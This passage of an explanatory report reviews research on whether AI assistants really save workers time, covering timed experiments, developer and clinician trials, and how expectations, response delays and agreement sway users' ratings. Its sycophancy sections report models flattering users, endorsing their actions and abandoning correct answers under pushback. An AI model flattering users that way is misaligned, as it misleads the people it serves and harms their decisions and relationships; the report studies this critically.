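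The support agents had the assistant running during every chat, so the gain applied to nearly all of their work. An agent who solves 15% more problems in a 40-hour week would need 46 hours to solve the same number without help, and a less skilled agent would need 52. In few other jobs can an assistant help with so much of the work. Even so, a novice probably wouldn't report saving 12 hours, since their shift still ends at the same time and they may hardly remember doing the job without the assistant.

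### Does training help?

About a third of AI users in the Northeastern survey said their employer had given them formal training. Of those with training, 83% reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. Training may explain the gap, but employers are also more likely to train people whose jobs suit AI, and a company that pays for a course has probably also paid for a good assistant and told staff what they may use it for. Keen users may also be the first to sign up for training.

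Differences between jobs could explain the whole gap between trained and untrained users. In a hypothetical case where training has no effect, 90% of users might save time in jobs that suit AI and 55% in other jobs. If 80% of trained users and 34% of untrained users had suitable jobs, then 83% of trained users and 67% of untrained users would save time, as in the survey.

A convincing test of training would give everyone the same assistant and train a random half. In the customer support study, agents got access only after a three-hour online session, so its results combine the effects of the session and the assistant. The study does show that people can benefit without extensive training, since the agents received no more training on the assistant after that session and most of the improvement appeared within the first month. In the writing experiment, people finished much sooner after little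 more than signing up for ChatGPT.

Even if training caused the entire difference, extending it to every current user would raise the share of users who save an hour or more only from about 73% to 83%, and the share of all workers who do from 33% to 37%. Training could have a larger effect if it led non-users to start, but a comparison among users alone cannot show whether it does.

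## Do reported savings match measured time?

Reported savings often don't match measured time, and some of the largest errors occur on short tasks. In one set of experiments, people expected an assistant to save them nearly a minute on small everyday tasks, but it saved only a few seconds. In another, software developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People's sense that an assistant makes work easier is better supported than their sense that it saves time. Several groups of clinicians felt less burdened with AI even when computer records showed little or no time saved.

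### Predicted and actual time on everyday tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 US adults from the research website Prolific. The experiments used 24 tasks of the kind people bring to chatbots, in 12 pairs with one easier and one harder task. For example, people named one Olympic medallist or five, added two numbers or seven, and wrote a general thank-you message or a more specific one. Even the harder tasks take under five minutes without help. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and appeared in a chat box on the same page.

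In the main experiment, 600 people read the tasks and predicted how much time and effort each would take, alone and with the assistant. A sample of 1,001 people then did four tasks each. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or with the assistant, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took. People with the assistant had to send it at least one request. After each task, everyone rated their effort on five questions from the NASA-TLX, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They removed wrong and careless answers, so the times are for acceptable work.

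| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

Yu and colleagues call the error about time the speedup illusion. If t is the average actual time and t̂ the average predicted time, the illusion occurs when:

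t̂(alone) − t̂(AI) > t(alone) − t(AI)

People expected to save 55.7 seconds, more than seven times the 7.5 seconds they actually saved. Even that 7.5-second saving could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the error came from the time with AI. People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but the tasks took twice as long with the assistant as they expected. In symbols, t̂(AI) < t(AI). (One sentence in the paper has this inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own figures.)

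People expected human help to save less time. Some of the 600 predicted how long the tasks would take with help from another, highly intelligent participant, and they expected this to save about 11 seconds.

### Why the assistant took longer than expected

Yu and colleagues divide the time with AI into writing the request, waiting for the answer, and reading and using the answer. Writing the request took an average of 48.7 seconds, and reading and using the answer took 37.6. These two add up to the full 86 seconds, so one of them must include the wait, which has no figure of its own.

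Many people kept the first part short by copying their request straight from the instructions, as happened with 41% of requests. They took 66.2 seconds per task, compared with 102.0 seconds for people who wrote their own request. Even 66.2 seconds is about 50% longer than the predicted average.

On the easier tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without, so the assistant slowed them down by 10 seconds. If half of the tasks people did were easy, the overall averages imply that the harder tasks took about 102 seconds with AI and 127 without, a saving of 25 seconds. The table shows ten tasks on which the assistant made a clear difference.

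| Task | Difference with AI |
|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence review of a water bottle | 89 seconds faster |
| Rewrite a long paragraph more clearly | 81 seconds faster |
| Find five other words for "enjoy" | 57 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 200-word text in a sentence | 37 seconds faster |
| Add seven numbers | 31 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 50-word text in a sentence | 23 seconds faster |
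| Respond to a long moral dilemma | 22 seconds slower |
| Name an Olympic medallist | 31 seconds slower |
| Name the colour that white and black make | 35 seconds slower |
| Name the colour that six colours make | 41 seconds slower |

People were slower with the assistant on one other task, and it made no clear difference on the remaining 13. Most results fit the earlier example, in which an assistant saved time on a report but not on a thank-you note. Neither thank-you message in this experiment was among the six faster tasks. The moral dilemma is an exception because it required some writing. Perhaps people still had to decide what they thought and also had to read the assistant's opinion.

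### Effort is a separate question

The assistant made the work feel easier, with lower effort ratings on 17 of the 24 tasks, including some on which it saved no time. The reduction in effort was over two thirds of what people had predicted, but the reduction in time was only about an eighth of what they had predicted.

The error about effort also has a different source. People correctly predicted how much effort they would need with AI, but overestimated the effort of working alone. Yu and colleagues call this the offloading illusion. They cite earlier research in which people expected unaided work to be harder than it was. For example, someone may dread adding seven numbers and then find it isn't so bad.

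A person can be right that an assistant helped even if the task took them ten seconds longer with it, but they would be wrong to report that it saved them time.

In the other two experiments, where people could choose whether to use the assistant, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 compared with 1.99 in the first). People may have turned to it when they were stuck, so the difference probably doesn't mean that AI made the tasks harder. This also makes the comparison less reliable than the one in which the researchers decided who used AI.

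### Does experience correct the error?

People also underestimated how often they would use the assistant. Participants asked to predict said they would prefer AI for 33% of tasks, but 498 other participants used it for 47% in an experiment. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody expected to want AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of people used it for that. The chat box was directly below the space for the answer, which may have tempted people to use it. One participant in a later experiment said they used AI "because it was there".

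That later experiment, with 592 people, tested whether practice would make them more realistic. The researchers assigned some people to do two tasks with AI, others to do two tasks alone, and a control group to fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the assistant.

People who started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. Those who started alone were about as likely to use it as the control group. This suggests that the gap arose because using AI encouraged people to use it again, not because working alone discouraged them.

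People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, although both groups generally agreed. The people who chose AI took 7 seconds longer on average. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using an assistant makes people overestimate its speed and so use it more. But they accept that people may simply have stuck with the method they had just used. The experiment lasted only a few minutes, so it doesn't show what regular users learn over several months.

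### How far the result extends

These experiments covered only tasks under five minutes. When Noy and Zhang timed people on writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, ChatGPT cut the time by 40%. The average saving of 7.5 seconds also depends on the mix of tasks, and the main experiment made people use AI for tasks many would do in their heads.

The participants were paid volunteers with no personal stake in the answers. Someone writing to a real friend might spend longer on both the request and the result. The predictions and the actual times also came from largely separate samples, with 307 people in both, so the experiments can show that people are wrong on average, but not which people are wrong or by how much.

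GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might answer faster and need less correction, but people would still have to write the request, which took more than half of the time.

People in the main experiment made predictions, while workers in the national surveys look back on a week they have just finished. This is the most important limit on using the experiment to interpret surveys, because estimates made afterwards might be more accurate. A trial with software developers tested both kinds of estimate.

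### Software developers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which the research organisation METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and then METR randomly decided whether they could use it. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools at the time.

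The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The number of tasks was small, so the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%, but a saving of 20% was very unlikely. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

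Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, because 119 is 80% of 149. The developer has overestimated the time without AI by about half. Workers in the national surveys have to make the same kind of estimate.

The developers judged time much better in other ways. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they had a good idea of which tasks were long. They also logged the trial's "measured" times themselves, with screen recordings as a check. Apparently, people can keep a reasonable record of how long they worked but have trouble judging how long the same work would have taken under other conditions.

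The recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write requests, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which they may have mistaken for being faster. Office workers could easily make the same mistake. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether the developers were giving up speed for ease.

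The result comes from experts working on large, familiar projects with tools that are now well out of date. It is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on developers today, and it is even less reliable for other tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

### What changed by 2026

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools that could carry out longer tasks on their own. It included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new ones in 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown for the new ones.

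METR believes the real savings were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the hardest to study. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

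A trial can understate time savings if developers keep out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but if the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else. They found it hard to say how much time each task had taken, which makes measured times less reliable when tasks overlap.

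The developers could partly tell which tasks AI would help with, even if they were poor judges of how much time it would save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

### Clinicians and drafted replies

Researchers can test the savings clinicians report because the software that holds patients' records logs much of what clinicians do. Many hospitals have added a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The doctor or nurse can edit the draft or write a new reply.

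Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 52 physicians in San Diego in 2023. They randomly chose who would receive AI-drafted replies immediately and who would wait three weeks, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, presumably because they had both the message and a draft to read. They spent 5.9% less time replying, though that difference could be due to chance, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Some physicians still valued the drafts because they were a kinder starting point than what the physicians might have written themselves.

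*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford in the summer of 2023. The logs showed no time saving, as reading and answering a message took an average of 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it. Yet among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they felt less exhausted. Before the pilot they expected the tool to save time, and afterwards they believed this just as strongly.

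Neither half of this contrast is as strong as it looks. Clinicians used a draft for only about 20% of the replies where one was available. If each draft they used had saved 30 seconds, the average would have fallen by only about 6, which would be hard to detect when individual clinicians' times varied so much. It is also hard to see how drafts that people mostly ignored could lower their workload by almost a quarter. The pilot had no comparison group, so something else may have changed over those weeks, or the clinicians may have rated their work more favourably because they expected the tool to help. (The next section looks at expectations.)

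*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that when clinicians kept at least a tenth of a draft, they typically spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for a reply from scratch. But they took 53 seconds to get started instead of 34, and the total time was about the same (153 and 157 seconds). Clinicians may well remember the typing they avoided and overlook the extra reading.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern across 35 studies of drafted replies. Recorded time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages.

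Clinicians can distinguish between less mental effort and less time spent when asked about each separately. In a survey included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 72% of clinicians believed that AI drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% believed the drafts could reduce the time spent on messages.

### Clinicians and automatic notes

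A second tool, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two such products with 238 physicians. For two months, a third used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third used Nabla, and the rest worked as usual.

| Change compared with working as usual | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
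| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (could be chance) | −9.5% |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 (borderline) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 (borderline) |

The physicians with DAX Copilot saved no detectable time, but their task load fell at least as much as it did for those with Nabla. The two products may not differ, because their ranges of uncertainty overlap on every measure. But nothing in the trial suggests that physicians felt relief in proportion to the minutes they saved. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and they all knew whether they had one.

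Clinicians in a Hawaii pilot reported far larger savings than the computer recorded. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, surveyed 79 clinicians before and after a three-month trial of a scribe called Abridge. The number who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. If we count "eight hours or more" as eight and use the middle of each lower range, the average fell from about 4.5 hours a week to 2.6, a saving of 1.9 hours.

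The change measured in the logs was much smaller. Among the 45 clinicians who used the scribe most, after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, and this could be due to chance. The scribe did save them some time, since their total time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day.

Error probably explains only part of the gap between 1.9 hours and 18 minutes. The survey included clinicians who seldom used the scribe. On weekdays, the log counted work as after-hours only before 7 am or after 5:30 pm, so a doctor who finished seeing patients at 4 pm and wrote notes until 5:30 could report 90 minutes that the log didn't count as after-hours. But clinicians' estimates were already about twice the logged time before they had the scribe (4.5 hours a week, compared with 2.3). If people overestimate the time a tedious job takes both before and after a change, they will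 overestimate the saving too.

Logs can also be wrong, because they often record how long a note was open on the screen, including time the doctor spent talking or doing something else. To avoid this, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, sent observers to 169 consultations with nine doctors in Singapore. Doctors spent 4.5 minutes per patient on documentation with a scribe and 5.3 without, a saving of 15%. The total time per patient hardly changed, at 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without. Doctors with the scribe spent more of the consultation looking at the patient, so they may have noticed a real improvement even though it would not have let them go home earlier. The doctors were experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed, so others might save less.

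Less evidence of this kind exists for ordinary chatbots. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents. Regular users were more likely to consider these tools useful. But after adjustment for other differences between the groups, their documentation burden was only 4.8 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

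### When users' reports are most and least reliable

Users seem to be fairly good at ranking tasks. The developers knew which tasks would take longer and had some idea of where AI would help. Yu and colleagues' participants knew how long they would take alone. If a worker says an assistant helps more with reports than with emails, that ranking is probably more trustworthy than their estimate of the hours saved on either. Ratings of effort are probably more trustworthy than estimated hours too, because they directly describe how the work felt. In the main everyday-task experiment, people randomly assigned to use AI reported less effort.

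Estimates of time saved are least reliable for short tasks, because a few seconds of typing and reading can cancel the whole benefit. In the UK Department for Business and Trade's pilot, staff recorded saving about 12 minutes per email in their diaries, but in the department's timed test a short email took less than 8 minutes to write without Copilot. The emails in the diaries may have been longer, but an average saving of 12 minutes still looks too high.

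Estimates are also doubtful when AI replaces one kind of work with another. A person who used to write and now mostly reads and corrects has to compare two different activities from memory. This gets harder the longer they have used an assistant. An office worker who hasn't written a difficult email alone for two years may no longer know how long it used to take. Some of METR's developers were unwilling to work without AI to find out how long their own tasks would take.

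This does not mean everyone exaggerates. About half of the AI users in Suh and Oh's Korean survey reported savings close to zero. METR remains hopeful that carefully worded questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, can produce useful answers. A later section covers its 2026 survey on both value and speed.

There is also no single correction for the two or three hours a week that workers report saving in national surveys. The developers in early 2025 were wrong about the direction of the effect, while the clinicians in Hawaii did save time, but apparently less than they thought. None of these studies timed people who had answered the national surveys' question. The closest check is Dillon and colleagues' field experiment, in which access to Copilot cut recorded email time by 1.3 hours a week. US users report saving 2.2 hours, but the experiment's figure leaves out other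 work and includes people who rarely opened Copilot. A saving of about two hours a week is therefore believable for office workers who use an assistant regularly, but much less so for people who mostly ask it quick questions.

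## What besides performance makes an assistant seem helpful?

How helpful an assistant seems depends partly on things unrelated to how well it does the task. In randomised experiments, people's ratings changed with how long they waited for an answer and whether the assistant took their side. What they had read about the assistant beforehand also seems to affect their ratings. Most of these effects are modest, and ratings also reflect real differences between models. But these effects may help explain results like those of the Stanford pilot, where clinicians felt relieved by a tool whose drafts they seldom used.

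### What people expect

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a description of an assistant is wrong. Each of 162 Americans used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A page introduced the model by name and listed scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. For another third it described a better model from the same company, and for the rest it described a worse one.

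Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use with questions adapted from UTAUT, and its intelligence on a separate scale.

| Average rating before use | Read about a better model | Read an accurate page | Read about a worse model |
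|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

After the tasks, people who had read about a better model lowered their opinion of the one they had used, and people who had read about a worse model raised theirs. This narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it. The description affected frequent chatbot users no less than other people.

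GPT-5 scored the quality of the work. The description had no clear effect on the scores, but each step up in model strength, from the weakest model to the strongest, raised them by 0.44 standard deviations.

Morabito and colleagues compared the change in each person's ratings with three other measures separately to find out what changed people's minds. Squaring their coefficients gives the share of the variation that each measure accounts for.

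| Measure | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | 0% | 1% |
| Whether the model met the person's expectations | 22% | 25% |
| Change in the person's confidence in doing the tasks with it | 22% | 13% |

These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Someone who expects a good model, gets one and produces good work has no reason to change their rating, so quality could strongly affect final ratings without predicting how they change. The quality scores were also noisy, which hides real relationships. GPT-5's scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as closely as the raters' scores correlated with one another. A person who says the model exceeded their expectations is also almost bound to rate it higher than before, so the 22% and 25% partly measure the same thing.

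The paper is also inconsistent about the order of events, placing the first ratings before the page about the model in its description of the procedure but after it in its analysis. If the ratings came first, the page cannot have caused the initial gap. The order given in the procedure is probably a mistake, because a gap in intelligence ratings this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

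Expectations also changed how people worked. When making up phrases, people who had read about a better model sent more messages but kept them shorter, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the model's wording. Those who had read about a worse model wrote longer messages and built more on its suggestions. An employer who oversells an assistant may therefore disappoint staff and also lead them to hand in its answers with fewer changes.

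### How long they wait

People may find a slower assistant more useful, even though it saves them less time. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer. Everyone used GPT-4o, and answers appeared at the same speed once they began. Half the participants did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the other half did three advice tasks, such as helping a friend who was considering a career change.

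People who waited 9 seconds rated the answers 6.44 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.19 for those who waited 2 seconds. Ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Every group used the same model, so the longer wait could not have made the answers better.

Participants sent an average of 5.7 requests each, so those in the 9-second group spent about 40 seconds longer waiting in total than those in the 2-second group:

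5.7 × (9 − 2) = 40 seconds

They still found the assistant more useful. The 20-second group waited an extra 1 minute 43 seconds or so, and did not clearly differ from either of the other groups in how useful they found the assistant.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference to them, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. Outside the experiment, people often have good reason to connect waiting with quality, because many assistants offer a slower mode that reasons for longer before answering.

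The effect of longer waits on usefulness is less certain than their effect on thoughtfulness. Tan and colleagues tested seven qualities, and longer waits made no clear difference to the other five, including trust and whether the answers met expectations. They also excluded 63 people whose waits ran too far over the intended length, which can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The type of task mattered more than the wait. People rated the assistant's usefulness 6.52 on creative tasks and 6.18 on advice.

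### Whether it agrees with them

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how users respond to sycophancy.

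In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant instructed to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done.

After the live conversations, people who had used the endorsing assistant rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a 7-point scale, or about 9%. They also trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. But they were more convinced that they had been right (by 1.03 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). In the imagined disputes, 50% of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

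The evidence that the flattering advice was worse is clearer for the imagined disputes than for the real ones. The forum had given a verdict on the imagined disputes, but no outsider judged who was at fault in the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also had no neutral assistant, so the flattering assistant's higher ratings could mean that people like flattery or only that they dislike criticism.

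In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), those who discussed personal matters with a flattering assistant found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral or challenging one. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

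But more flattery is not always better. The table compares results from these studies and two others.

| Comparison | Which assistant people rated higher |
|---|---|
| Endorsing or disapproving (Cheng and colleagues) | Endorsing, by 0.46 points out of 7 for quality |
| Flattering or neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Flattering, for helpfulness |
| Ordinary or accuracy first (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) | Ordinary, by 0.64 points out of 5 for satisfaction |
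| Ordinary or flattering (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) | No clear difference |
| Ordinary or more flattering (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Ordinary, by 0.07 points for usefulness |

The third and fourth rows come from a part of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* in which 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day week. The assistant instructed to put accuracy first was the least popular. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. By the end, that assistant was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. The least popular assistant was therefore the hardest to talk out of a correct answer, but participants rated it on matters of opinion and never saw the test, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant.

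Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,510 people making choices about things like savings, taxes and sharing money. Their ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, and 62% of the points it raised supported what the person was inclined to do. When they instructed it to be more supportive, the share rose to 77% and people found it slightly less useful. People seem to dislike being contradicted, but extra flattery adds little or nothing once an assistant is as agreeable as today's ordinary ones.

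People can spot flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated highly flattering chatbots as much more sycophantic than less flattering ones, by 2.32 standard deviations. But when Cheng and colleagues asked for general impressions, people often described the assistant that took their side as objective, fair or honest. They may notice flattery when a question draws attention to it but overlook it when talking about their own quarrel.

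### How the answer is presented

Agreement and a friendly tone usually come together, so it helps to change one without the other. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments in their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the flattering and critical replies in the tone of a close friend, keeping the content the same. The warmer wording made no clear difference to how people rated the quality of the reply or to whether they thought they were in the right. Whether the reply was flattering or critical mattered much more.

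Who people think wrote a reply matters more than how warm it is. In the other imagined-dispute experiment, people read the same replies, but some believed that a person had written them. Those people rated the replies' quality 0.64 points higher, which is not much less than the 0.90 points that replies gained by taking the reader's side. An assistant may therefore seem less helpful than a human adviser who gives identical advice.

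Showing when an assistant is unsure can improve people's decisions without improving their opinion of it. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, highlighting doubtful figures helped people choose correctly but did not raise their ratings of the assistant. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to add the highlights.

The effect of length is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied length alone. A long answer with headings and bullet points may look more thorough than a short one with the same facts, but it also takes longer to read. A confident tone may reassure people whether or not the answer is right. Morabito and colleagues cite research in which people relied on misleading features of language when judging text. This makes such effects plausible but doesn't show how large they are for everyday requests.

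### How impressions change over weeks

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of practical work. About half, chosen at random, had access to assistants, and the rest had only the ordinary internet. Between weeks 2 and 8, people with assistants came to think the assistants had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that an assistant would have helped.

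A likely reason is that users had seen the assistant make mistakes, while the others could imagine one that worked well. However, the two groups answered different questions, since users judged an assistant they had tried and the others guessed about one they had not, perhaps while growing tired of searching the web.

The same people might therefore rate an assistant differently after two months than after two weeks. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a few minutes with an assistant made people more inclined to use it again, but longer experience may make them more critical. It does not always, since the Stanford clinicians still believed after their pilot that drafted replies saved time.

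In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, ratings of helpfulness did not rise, but people felt increasingly understood, especially by the flattering assistant, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Someone might therefore keep returning to an assistant because they feel understood, even if they find it no more helpful than at first. Using the flattering assistant also left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than using the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

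### What this means for developers

Developers often train models by showing people several answers, recording which they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those. They can also use ratings to decide which version to release, and public leaderboards rank models by users' votes. If people prefer answers that take their side, training on those preferences rewards a model for agreeing even when the user is wrong.

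Cheng and colleagues think that this has probably already made models more flattering, and that companies have little reason to reverse it because people return to assistants they like. They did not test this by training models on ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, and every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. But models have not become more one-sided since 2024. This could be because developers had already reached the level of agreement that users like best, which could still be harmful.

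These influences need different remedies. Hiding a model's name removes much of the effect of its reputation, though some users may recognise its style. Developers can equalise waiting times when they compare two models. Neither step helps with flattery, because it is part of the answer itself. To detect flattery, developers need a measure other than the user's approval, such as whether the facts are right or the user made a better decision.

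The case for still using ratings is that they also contain information about real help. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly gave people either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 without saying which. People rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The researchers did not report whether the people who gave the highest ratings gained the most, so the evidence that ratings reflect help is indirect.

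Ki and colleagues' translation experiment allows a more direct comparison, because it measured both how helpful people found each aid and how often they made correct decisions with it. The aid that people rated least helpful also led to the fewest correct decisions. People gave the other three identical ratings, although those aids were not equally effective. Ratings may therefore help identify a poor tool without showing which of several decent ones works best.

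More specific questions may also help. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral assistant. The flattering one scored much higher for emotional support and making people feel valued, but no better for practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about helpfulness would have combined these answers, so a developer could have mistaken comfort for better advice.

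## What happens to the time saved, and how much is it worth to users?

Most people who save time at work with an assistant spend it on other work. In a large Danish study, 85% of those who reported a saving moved on to different tasks and 6% took more leisure, while government records showed no detectable change in users' pay or hours. People also spend some of the saved time giving the assistant background information and correcting what it produces. An hour saved may therefore be worth much less to the user than an hour off. When researchers asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, the median user wanted about $11.

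### Time spent looking after the assistant

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Work AI Institute's survey of 6,000 computer-based workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. These workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, four or five times the average in the national surveys. But they also spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting". The first four rows of the table break down this time. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published percentages.

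| Weekly time with AI | Hours |
|---|---|
| Giving it background information | 2.3 |
| Checking its output | 2.2 |
| Fixing problems with its output | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 |
| Using it to produce work | 6.2* |
| Learning about it and building automated helpers | 4.7* |

Subtracting 6.4 from 11 to get a net saving of 4.6 hours makes sense only if people had not already allowed for the 6.4 hours when they answered.

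Respondents probably had not subtracted the time they spent using the tools from the 11 hours a week they reported saving. They said that AI automates 27% of their work output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, so the 11 hours may be that percentage converted into time. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, also thinks most people don't realise how much time they spend on the tools to get the savings they report, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*.

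But if the 11 hours saved don't already account for any of the time people spend with AI, subtracting 6.4 hours is not enough. Workers spend another 6.2 hours using AI to produce work, and subtracting that too would turn the saving into a loss of 1.6 hours a week. Subtracting the time spent on learning as well would make the loss 6.3 hours. That is hard to believe because 75% of the workers say that AI makes them more productive, though people can be wrong about that. More likely, these figures are rough estimates of different things and are not comparable enough to subtract one from another.

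Workers would spend some of the 6.4 hours even without AI, since a person who writes a report alone still has to gather facts and check them. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. Careful checking may contribute to those gains.

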